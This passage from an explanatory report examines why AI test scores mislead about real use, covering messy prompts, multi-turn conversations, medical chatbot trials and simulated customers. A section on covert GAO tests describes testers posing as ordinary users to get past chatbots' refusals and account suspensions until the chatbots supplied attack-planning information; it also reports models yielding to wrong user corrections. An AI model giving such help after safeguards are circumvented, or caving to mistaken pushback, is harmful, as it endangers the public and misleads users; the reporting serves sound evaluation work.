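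The order is plausible, but the sizes of the effects are less certain. The clear and bad-weather scenes came from different image collections, which may differ in much more than weather. One detector scored slightly higher in fog than in clear conditions. Fog probably didn't help it, but the foggy scenes may have been easier in some other way. The night figure also gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, although the night images contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. Accuracy at night fell by 22–34% for cars and by 73–91% for trucks. Mahin and colleagues say their design isolates the effect of the environment, which is too strong a claim for a comparison across two collections.

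Uncontrolled comparisons can even show an effect in the wrong direction. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and represents a scene as a cloud of points. They sorted two collections of winter driving scenes by how much snow was falling and found that car detection improved as the snow got heavier, which, taken at face value, would mean that snow helps lidar.

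To separate the causes, Yang and Bos filtered the falling snowflakes out of the same scans and ran the detectors again. In the collection with the heaviest snow, accuracy rose by an average of 6.72%, so the flakes had been reducing it. In the other collection, the filter made almost no difference. The upward trend remained in both, so something else in the snowier scenes was making cars easier to find. Cars in those scenes returned more laser points. One likely reason is that snow settling on a car makes it bulkier and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas smooth paint can reflect it away. Filtering the same scans in software changed only one factor, the falling snow, and revealed harm that the benefit of snow on the cars would otherwise have masked.

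### The Air Force's 90% was never a test score

In a US Air Force case from 2021, an experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson that Defense One covered in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. People often retell the case as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, but the article's title gives 90% as the program's own estimate of its success rate.

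The 90% was the program's confidence in its answers, most of which were wrong. The article gives no accuracy figure for the first set of data, so the size of the fall is unknown. No one can attribute the fall to the camera angle, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson blamed the training data. His account is a warning about narrow training and testing, but it consists of spoken remarks with no published data, so it can't support a precise estimate.

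The misplaced confidence is arguably more worrying, as Simpson also thought, because a system that stays confident in unfamiliar conditions gives no warning that a person should take over the decision. Mahin and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, the average difference between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. For three detectors from the YOLO family, the error stayed below 0.03 in every kind of weather, even though their accuracy at night fell by more than half. For another detector, DETR, it was 0.44 in clear conditions and rose to 0.58 at night. Simpson's figures imply a difference of about 0.65 between confidence and accuracy.

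### How often the changed condition occurs

The IIHS experiment shows that reflective strips can make an emergency braking system fail, but its 84% and 88% figures are not estimates of how often the Honda and the Mazda would hit pedestrians at night. If IIHS made about the same number of runs for each combination, nearly a quarter of the runs involved strips, far more than their likely share of encounters on an ordinary street. The experiment also covered only three cars, and IIHS says it is unclear how many other systems have the same problem.

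Adding conditions quickly increases the number of runs needed, because conditions interact and so have to be tested in combination. IIHS's four outfits and three light levels make 12 combinations on low beams. Testing each of them in wet and dry weather and at two speeds would make 48, or nearly 200 runs per car at four runs each.

How much the strips matter depends on whose risk is being measured. If one in 500 of the pedestrians a Honda encounters at night wore reflective strips (an invented figure), and its emergency braking failed for all of them, the strips would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the car's overall failure rate. In that case, the failure rate for a night road crew who all wear strips would be 100%.

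## Experiments that replace clean prompts with messy ones

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a language model by changing the wording or delivery of a benchmark question and comparing the answers. Each changed version is a condition in the formula for the test-use gap, and the experiment estimates the model's failure rate under that condition.

A benchmark prompt is clean if it is complete, correctly spelled and in standard English, arrives in one message, and has a single answer that somebody can check. People's own requests can depart from this in many ways. A clean question from a patient might be "I have had a tight chest for two days, mostly on stairs. Should I see a doctor?" The same patient could also write any of these (the examples are invented):

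| Departure | Messy version |
|---|---|
| Several messages | "Should I see a doctor?", then "My chest is tight", then "Two days now, mostly on stairs" |
| Typing errors | "I have had a tihgt chest for two dyas, mostly on stiars. Shoud I see a doctor?" |
| Hedged tone | "I think I've maybe had a sort of tight chest for two days, mostly on stairs. Should I see a doctor?" |
| Colourful tone | "Wow, my chest has been really, really tight for two days, mostly on stairs! Should I see a doctor?" |
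| Notes | "tight chest, 2 days, mostly stairs, see doctor?" |
| Dialect | "Ma chest's been awfy tight for twa days, maistly on the stairs. Should ah see a doctor?" |
| Missing detail | "My chest is tight. Should I see a doctor?" |

### Details that arrive one message at a time

The best-known of these experiments splits a request over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school maths problems. For each task, the researchers cut 90 to 120 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. A simulated user, itself a language model, revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran each combination of model, instruction and delivery method ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

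In one of the maths problems, which the 2025 version prints in both forms, a boy called Jay needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. In the split form, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, and may not mention the melting until the fifth message. A model that answers before then will get three hours and have to abandon that answer when the last detail arrives. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

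Scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the clean prompt. This is a relative fall, not 39 percentage points, and it can correspond to a much larger relative increase in failures. These are the failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the four tasks with pass-or-fail scoring:

| Task | Clean prompt | Bullet list in one message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 27.4% |
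| Database queries | 7.0% | 13.5% | 54.0% |
| Commands to other software | 5.3% | 1.5% | 37.1% |
| School maths | 8.3% | 10.3% | 29.3% |

The bullet list is a control that puts all the pieces of the split version in one message. Across the 15 models, scores on the list averaged 95.1% of those on the clean prompt, so cutting up and rewording the instructions by themselves lowered scores only slightly. Most of the drop came from spreading the details over several messages.

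The scoring also favored the split version. A model could attempt an answer after every message, and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt, whereas the clean prompt allowed only one.

### The drop in newer models

GPT-4.1 and the other models in that experiment are now old. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

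The improvement may be smaller than the gap between those two figures, because The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with the bullet list, while the original 39% drop was measured against the clean prompt. Measured against the bullet list, the original drop was about 36%.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's 5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4, on 750 questions that require combining several facts. When a simulated user gave the details one at a time, the models' scores fell by 17% without access to documents and by 11.7% with a search tool that used the whole conversation as its query. These drops are smaller than 33%, but the tasks are different, so they don't show that newer models have improved by that much.

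Handa and Azad used the same bullet-list control to divide the total loss into two parts. Writing P for the average score under each form of delivery:

$$P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{split}} = (P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{list}}) + (P_{\text{list}} - P_{\text{split}})$$

The first bracket is the cost of rewording the question, and the second is the cost of spreading it over several messages. The results, in points on a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, depended heavily on how the system looked things up:

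| System | Rewording | Spreading over messages | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which first has a language model pick out the names in the question | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The keyword search did badly on the reworded question, but spreading the details over several messages helped it because each new message gave it another chance to find the right documents. Averaged over all seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by nearly six points and spreading out the details raised them by about half a point. For these systems, the net loss came from the wording rather than the spread of details across a conversation, the opposite of what Laban and colleagues found for models working alone.

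The size of the drop also varied widely between models. Luna had the highest score on clean questions and lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Gemma lost only 0.7. Llama 3.3 scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on clean questions but was level with it in conversation.

Developers can probably reduce the drop further. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small open models to wait or ask when a request is incomplete, then answer as they would if everything had come in one message. On school maths, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap between split-up and single-message requests, so the models already had the ability to solve the problems. But the training conversations were constructed the same way as the test conversations, so the gain may be smaller with people who reveal details in less orderly ways.

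### Typing errors and tone in messages from patients

Small changes within a single message can also affect the answer. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote just over 200 medical questions in nine ways. Some of the questions were posts from a Reddit forum, and others were patient questions attached to cancer case summaries that GPT-4 had written. Four models answered them: GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. The smaller Llama model also classified every reply by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have something like a laboratory test.

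Language models can give different answers to exactly the same message, so the researchers also sent the original messages again and subtracted that normal variation. These are the increases above it, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home:

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Advice wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hedged tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
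| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Across all nine rewrites, which also included changing or removing the patient's gender, advice changed about 7 percentage points more often than on a repeat of the same message, and wrongly switched to managing at home about 4 points more often. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that range counts changes in both directions. Typing errors, for instance, changed the advice without clearly shifting it towards less care.

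The same group then gave 36 medical students and four models the same treatment questions (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *The MedPerturb Dataset*). They concluded that changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the students.

That conclusion depends partly on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewritten one. This measure can be misleading here. A model that gives every patient the same advice scores zero because there is no variation to predict, even though its answers stay the same when the message is rewritten. The models in this experiment almost never recommended managing at home, so some of their apparent instability may come from the measure.

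A later benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), compares models with physicians as gender and tone vary. It warns that models could add to clinics' workload, especially when the wording changes. The 2025 experiment raised the opposite concern, that patients would get too little care. Messy wording can evidently affect medical advice, but not in a consistent direction.

### Format, dialect and missing details

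Bullet lists did little harm in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, though three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92% of their clean score. Multiple-choice questions are another format that benchmarks use far more than patients do. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined internal features of small Gemma and Qwen models as the format of medical questions changed. Features associated with the medical content changed less than comparable random ones. The models may represent the symptoms in either format but make errors later, when they produce an answer.

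Dialect is harder to assess. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) says language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier software but are still liable to misunderstand rare dialect phrases. This general observation doesn't include a failure rate for speakers of any particular dialect.

Leaving out details affects some models more than others. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient data was incomplete, while GPT-4o stayed fairly stable. GPT-4o's accuracy did fall when the prompt included someone else's opinion in an assertive tone.

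Models sometimes make more errors when prompts are written in clean, formal language. In an experiment reported by Live Science, models accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual, Reddit-style language. They accepted the same claims 46% of the time in formal clinical language, such as a hospital discharge note. A discharge note also implies that a doctor approved the advice, so the formal wording may not be the only cause. Still, a test made up entirely of casual messages would have missed most of these failures.

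### Whether the rewrite kept the meaning

If a rewrite changes the correct answer, a model may be right to change its answer too. The hedged example above has this problem. A patient who says they "maybe" had "a sort of tight chest" gives weaker evidence of a symptom than one who says they definitely had it, and "really, really tight" may mean a worse symptom. Gourabathina and colleagues had a language model add these kinds of words and checked the results by hand, but a doctor could still reasonably treat some of the rewritten messages differently from the originals.

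Typing errors, extra spaces and changes of case mostly avoid this difficulty because they keep the same words. Each changed advice about managing at home by 5 to 7 points more than repetition did, so changes in meaning cannot explain the whole effect. The larger figure for colourful language is less certain.

Removing a detail from a prompt nearly always changes the task. If a patient doesn't say how long a symptom has lasted, the best reply may be to ask, but a marking scheme that accepts only the answer to the original prompt would count that as a failure.

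One safeguard is a control like the bullet list, which shows how much of the drop remains when all the information is in one message. The acceptable loss is a matter of judgement. Handa and Azad required the reworded questions to keep at least 80% of the clean score without documents, though the largest model in each family kept 94.3% on average. Another safeguard is to ask experts to answer the rewritten version. If physicians change their advice too, the rewrite probably changed the meaning.

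### Steady averages and unstable answers

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. For a yes-or-no question, let g be the share of answers that go from wrong to right after a rewrite, and l the share that go from right to wrong. Then:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = g + l$$

Suppose a model advises 80 of 100 patients correctly. When their messages are reworded, ten of those 80 get wrong advice and ten of the other 20 get correct advice. Accuracy is still 80%, but the rewording changed the advice for 20 patients.

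Similarly, Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on the patient messages didn't change, even though more patients who needed care got advice to manage at home. An unnecessary appointment and a missed heart attack each count as one error in overall accuracy, so a test of medical advice should also report how often answers change and in which direction.

In a separate experiment with 1,333 exam-style cases, the models' diagnoses became about 7% less accurate after rewrites. The researchers say conversation amplified the problem, but their figures don't show this clearly. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5% when the model read a written case and 7.6% when it got the same facts through a dialogue.

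Laban and colleagues measured consistency by giving each model ten attempts at every instruction. They call the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Handa and Azad found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with unreliability up by 47%.

The pattern is partly a result of how the scores are calculated. On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten attempts are normally enough for a perfect aptitude score. If a model's success rate on a question falls from ten in ten to six in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from zero to 100. The figures show that the models can often still solve the problem, as the training results of Chen and colleagues also suggest. But for someone who asks only once, the chance of failure rises from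 zero to 40%.

### Whether users can recover

Real users can rephrase a question after a poor answer, so judging a model by a single reply to a messy message may overstate the harm. Laban and colleagues tried this by ending the split conversations with a message in which the simulated user said the earlier answers were wrong and restated every detail. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks with clean prompts and 59.1 with split ones. The restatement raised the split score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss.

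Starting a new conversation works better. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a bullet list with no earlier conversation, and Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and open a new chat. The objection is right about users who know to do this, but when users continue in the same conversation, the model's earlier mistakes remain there and can keep influencing its answers.

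The user also has to notice that something is wrong. The simulated user had an automatic marker to check answers, which most people lack. A programmer may find out when the code fails to run, but a patient who is advised to rest at home has little reason to ask again. Recovery is therefore least likely in some of the cases where errors matter most.

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied how models respond when users try to correct them on maths questions. Some models resisted almost every correction, including appropriate ones. Others were easy to manipulate, so a user who wrongly doubted a good answer could lead them to give a worse one.

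In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' own question threads, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. However, the later questions may have been harder, and without a single-message version of each thread, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the conversation.

None of these experiments measures how often people write in each of these ways, which is p(c) in the formula. Laban and colleagues call their work a stress test, but they expect the drop to be larger in real use, because their simulated user always supplied every necessary detail and never gave up. That is plausible for people who spread their requests over several messages. People who put everything in the first message, or start again when the answer looks wrong, would see a much smaller drop. Trials with human participants are needed to measure the net effect.

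## Trials with real people in place of ideal users

Participants in a trial ask, misunderstand and give up in their own ways. If they resemble the system's future users, these behaviors occur about as often in the trial as in real use. Many official tests assume an easier user who knows what to say, stays patient and tells the truth.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem at home. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, read one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought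 relevant.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the possible conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before replying. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

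For comparison, the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly. These are the shares of cases in which a relevant condition came up:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

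The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, more than 60 percentage points above the rate for people using a chatbot. The control group also did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. This implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers named one, so the scenarios were hard for people with or without a chatbot.

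The 60-point drop may overstate the harm done by conversation. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance of including a correct condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when they worked alone, part of their advantage came from the length of those lists.

The choice of care is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them did so in under 44.2%, a drop of at least 12 points. The chatbot groups and the control group did about equally well on this question, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

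### Where the conversations went wrong

The middle row of the table shows that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the full scenario, most likely because participants left out details the models needed. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the final answers, because participants left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned.

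Participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

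The models made mistakes of their own. One gave a British participant an Australian emergency number. In two conversations about a bleed on the brain, GPT-4o told one person to lie down in a dark room and correctly told another to seek emergency care. Both had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail people have no particular reason to mention if they don't know it matters.

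### Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

The same models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The exam scores did not predict which scenarios would give people trouble.

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, so the simulation reproduced part of the drop. But it showed no drop in choosing the right level of care, the measure that matters most for safety. The simulated patients chose correctly in 57.3% of conversations, about the same rate as the models alone.

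The simulation also predicted results for individual scenarios poorly. Simulated scores had no relationship to human scores for naming conditions, and only a weak one for choosing care. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios. Still, the simulated patients were clearly too uniform. For choosing care, all ten were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

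The trial has two main limits. The participants were acting out a written case, without the fear or pain of a real illness. Real patients might take more care over the conversation, or be too distressed to describe their symptoms well, so the direction of the error is unknown. The data also date from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

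*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. Paid participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer, discussed the questions with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The public dataset contains 7,336 of these conversations.

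MMLU is usually run by having the model reply with a single letter, and the model's accuracy in this format poorly predicted people's accuracy when they had its help. The two differed by an average of 21 percentage points across the two models and five sets of questions. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in free text, the difference fell to 10 points. About half the difference therefore came from the single-letter format, which a benchmark builder can change without recruiting participants.

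The gap between the models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o beat the small Llama by 25 points when both worked alone. With people, it led by nine points if they started with the chatbot and by five if they first tried the question themselves. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would overestimate the benefit of paying for the stronger model.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the person more or less copied out the question and submitted the model's answer. In the others, people often asked a related question and left out something essential. This hurt results even on questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself. When people using it got those questions wrong, it had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%.

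Most of these failures therefore happened before the person had received a correct answer. But in the Oxford trial, much of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, possibly because a chatbot discussing symptoms usually offers several possibilities, while a maths question has one answer that the user can copy.

People also corrected the models. With the small Llama, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes for them to catch, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. Testing a model alone can therefore be harder than real use, particularly when the model is weak and its users can spot its errors.

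Chang and colleagues then checked whether a simulated user could stand in for the participants. They compared several ways of predicting, question by question, how often people would get the right answer. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship:

| Predictor | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no special training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
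| Simulated user trained on the human conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

By this measure, testing with the untrained simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone. The simulated user made too few human mistakes, so the test overestimated how well people would do. Training the simulated user on real conversations improved the predictions, although for Llama they were then only slightly better than those from testing the model alone.

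### How a language model plays the customer

Simulated users matter most in tests of agents, because a customer service task takes many messages and each reply depends on the last. In tau-bench, one of the best known of these tests, an agent works for an airline or an online shop. Each of the 165 tasks starts with a written instruction describing what the customer wants, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model reads the instruction and writes the customer's messages. The agent replies, looks things up and changes bookings or orders, all within the company's policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result.

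The scoring is automatic, but the difficulty depends on the simulated customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the agent's task changes if the simulated customer reveals information too early, invents facts or stops too soon. The score may not show this change.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, depending on the model playing the customer.

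The simulated customers behaved differently from people in several ways. These are the shares of messages with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. They conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents, mainly by giving too much information at once and quietly trying something else when the agent makes a mistake.

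Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than it did with people, but four models built to imitate people or play roles made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the four followed the task instructions badly, so a simulated customer that causes more failures is not necessarily more realistic. In a small experiment, telling another model, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like the human participants made some of its habits more human, but its overall resemblance to people declined and its results became a worse guide to theirs.

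The automatic score had problems too. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The 14-point difference is still informative because the same program scored both sets of conversations, but 36.4% is a doubtful estimate of how many customers would leave dissatisfied.

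### Which people the simulation resembles

A second comparison found a smaller average difference but larger errors within that average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of tau-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To select the tasks, they ran every task five times with a simulated customer and chose three at each level of success, from zero to five successes. This selection set the average simulated success rate at 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

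On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The first difference is partly a statistical effect, because the same five runs were used both to select the tasks and to score the simulation. An agent that really succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in six, so some of the "hardest" tasks were probably easier than they looked. This effect doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks with the same simulated customer, so chance in the selection should have raised the later results.

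Success also depended on the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated average was close to the first figure, so a test based on this simulated customer would have overstated the agent's success with AAVE speakers by more than ten percentage points. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap between the two dialects was 19 points, although that comparison included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

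The choice of simulated customer also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same but changed the model playing the customer, its success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two developers testing the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore report scores about nine points apart.

Some researchers have found simulated users more dependable. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied models that question patients and refer them to a hospital department. It found that GPT-4o's simulated patients behaved much like three physicians playing patients, and that the results changed little when a different model played the patient. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because physicians know which symptoms matter, unlike many of the Oxford participants, and both models' simulated patients may be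 more cooperative than people.

Simulated users can be useful without being realistic. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained with simulated users learned ways of asking questions that carried over to people. But participants answered fewer questions than the researchers expected from the simulation's model of impatience, so the researchers still needed human trials to find out how long real users would keep answering. Outside customer service, simulated users can differ from people in more basic ways. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports that they talked far more than human participants, who did most of their task in silence.

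### Impatient, chatty and terse customers

Developers can make a simulated customer less cooperative on purpose. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, modelled four kinds of difficult behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the simulated customer does |
|---|---|
| Unavailable service | Asks for something the agent has no means of providing, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection |
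| Digression | Brings up personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them |
| Impatience | Gets angry after a failure or delay, and stays cynical for the rest of the conversation |
| Incomplete messages | Writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it |

One study tested five models as agents with difficult customers on 157 tau-bench tasks and 89 MultiWOZ booking tasks, with four attempts at each. The difficult behaviour significantly reduced success. Requests for unavailable services, for instance, lowered the success rate of all five models. Small models trained only on cooperative conversations improved much less with difficult customers than with cooperative ones. *AgentWorld* (2026) similarly argues that patient and impatient users expose different failures in the same task, so adding more tasks with the same polite customer will not reveal the failures that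 impatient users expose.

The agents fairly clearly did worse because of how the customers behaved, not because they lacked information. Shim and colleagues checked that every simulated customer eventually supplied all the necessary information, and reran any conversation where one didn't. This check makes the test easier than real use in one respect, because some real customers never supply a missing detail, or give up before they do. The experiment is also a stress test and doesn't measure how common each behaviour is.

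### Covert tests of four chatbots

Some users hide who they are or what they want. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how chatbots respond to such people. It released the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that GAO staff ran one covert test on each of four widely used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each test took less than 12 hours, and in every one the chatbot provided information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

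GAO assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving mass casualties and the other two to one involving economic harm. It did its own research and interviewed experts to check whether the chatbots' information was usable. None of the information was new, but GAO says the chatbots combined it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. Safeguards such as refusals and account suspensions activated in all four tests, but the testers got past them.

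According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, the testers used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, and all four chatbots refused them. GAO would have recorded four passes if it had stopped there, as a benchmark with a fixed list of prompts would.

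Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO counted whole tests instead, and by its standard ChatGPT failed the only one it took. Both figures are correct, but GAO's better reflects the risk, because someone planning an attack needs only one successful conversation.

Another advantage of covert testing is that a company cannot give special treatment to an account it doesn't recognise. GAO also tested the finished products, with their account monitoring and other safeguards, while many laboratory tests examine the model alone.

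The tests show that people posing as ordinary customers could get past the safeguards of four leading products within a day or two of work. Four tests are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed, and the testers were looking for failures. The results also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because GAO did not say which result belonged to which company and no chatbot faced both scenarios. The companies say they have changed their products since the spring.

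### When the user causes the failure

A trial with people measures the person and the product together, so a poor result is not always the model's fault. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was responsible:

| Cause of the failure | With people | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
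| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

This objection is fair when such trials are used to judge a model's knowledge. The models in the Oxford study had the medical knowledge to name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, but the participants' answers alone would not have shown that. Developers need tests of the model alone to find out whether to improve its knowledge or how it talks to people.

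But blame is harder to assign than it looks in the table, because a product's design affects how many mistakes its users make. In one Oxford conversation about gallstones, the participant didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. That could count as the user's error, but a doctor would have asked, and would not expect the patient to know which details matter. The GAO tests are an even clearer case. The person seeking to cause harm is plainly at fault, but the purpose of safeguards is to resist such people.

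Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how people do with it, whoever causes the errors, and how they would do without it:

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person with the system}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{person with the alternative})$$

Testing the model alone measures neither of these quantities. In the Oxford trial, people using the models did about as well at choosing care as people without them, and worse at naming conditions. A health service that relied on the 94.9% the models scored alone would have expected a large improvement and got none.

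In *ChatBench*, the benefit was usually positive. Among people who tried a question alone first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to spoil 10% of their right ones. If a is a person's accuracy without help, these rates give an accuracy with the chatbot of

$$0.90\,a + 0.54\,(1 - a)$$

which is higher than a whenever a is below about 84%. This assumes that the two rates are the same for strong and weak users, which may not hold.

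The two trials also had different control groups. Chang and colleagues compared people using a chatbot with people who had no help, whereas the Oxford control group could search the web. A chatbot can easily be better than no help but no better than a search engine, so a trial meant to inform a deployment decision should compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use.

Trials with people are slow, which limits how far their results apply to current products. *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford results in February 2026, almost 16 months after the last participant finished. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

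## Test results compared with what happened in use

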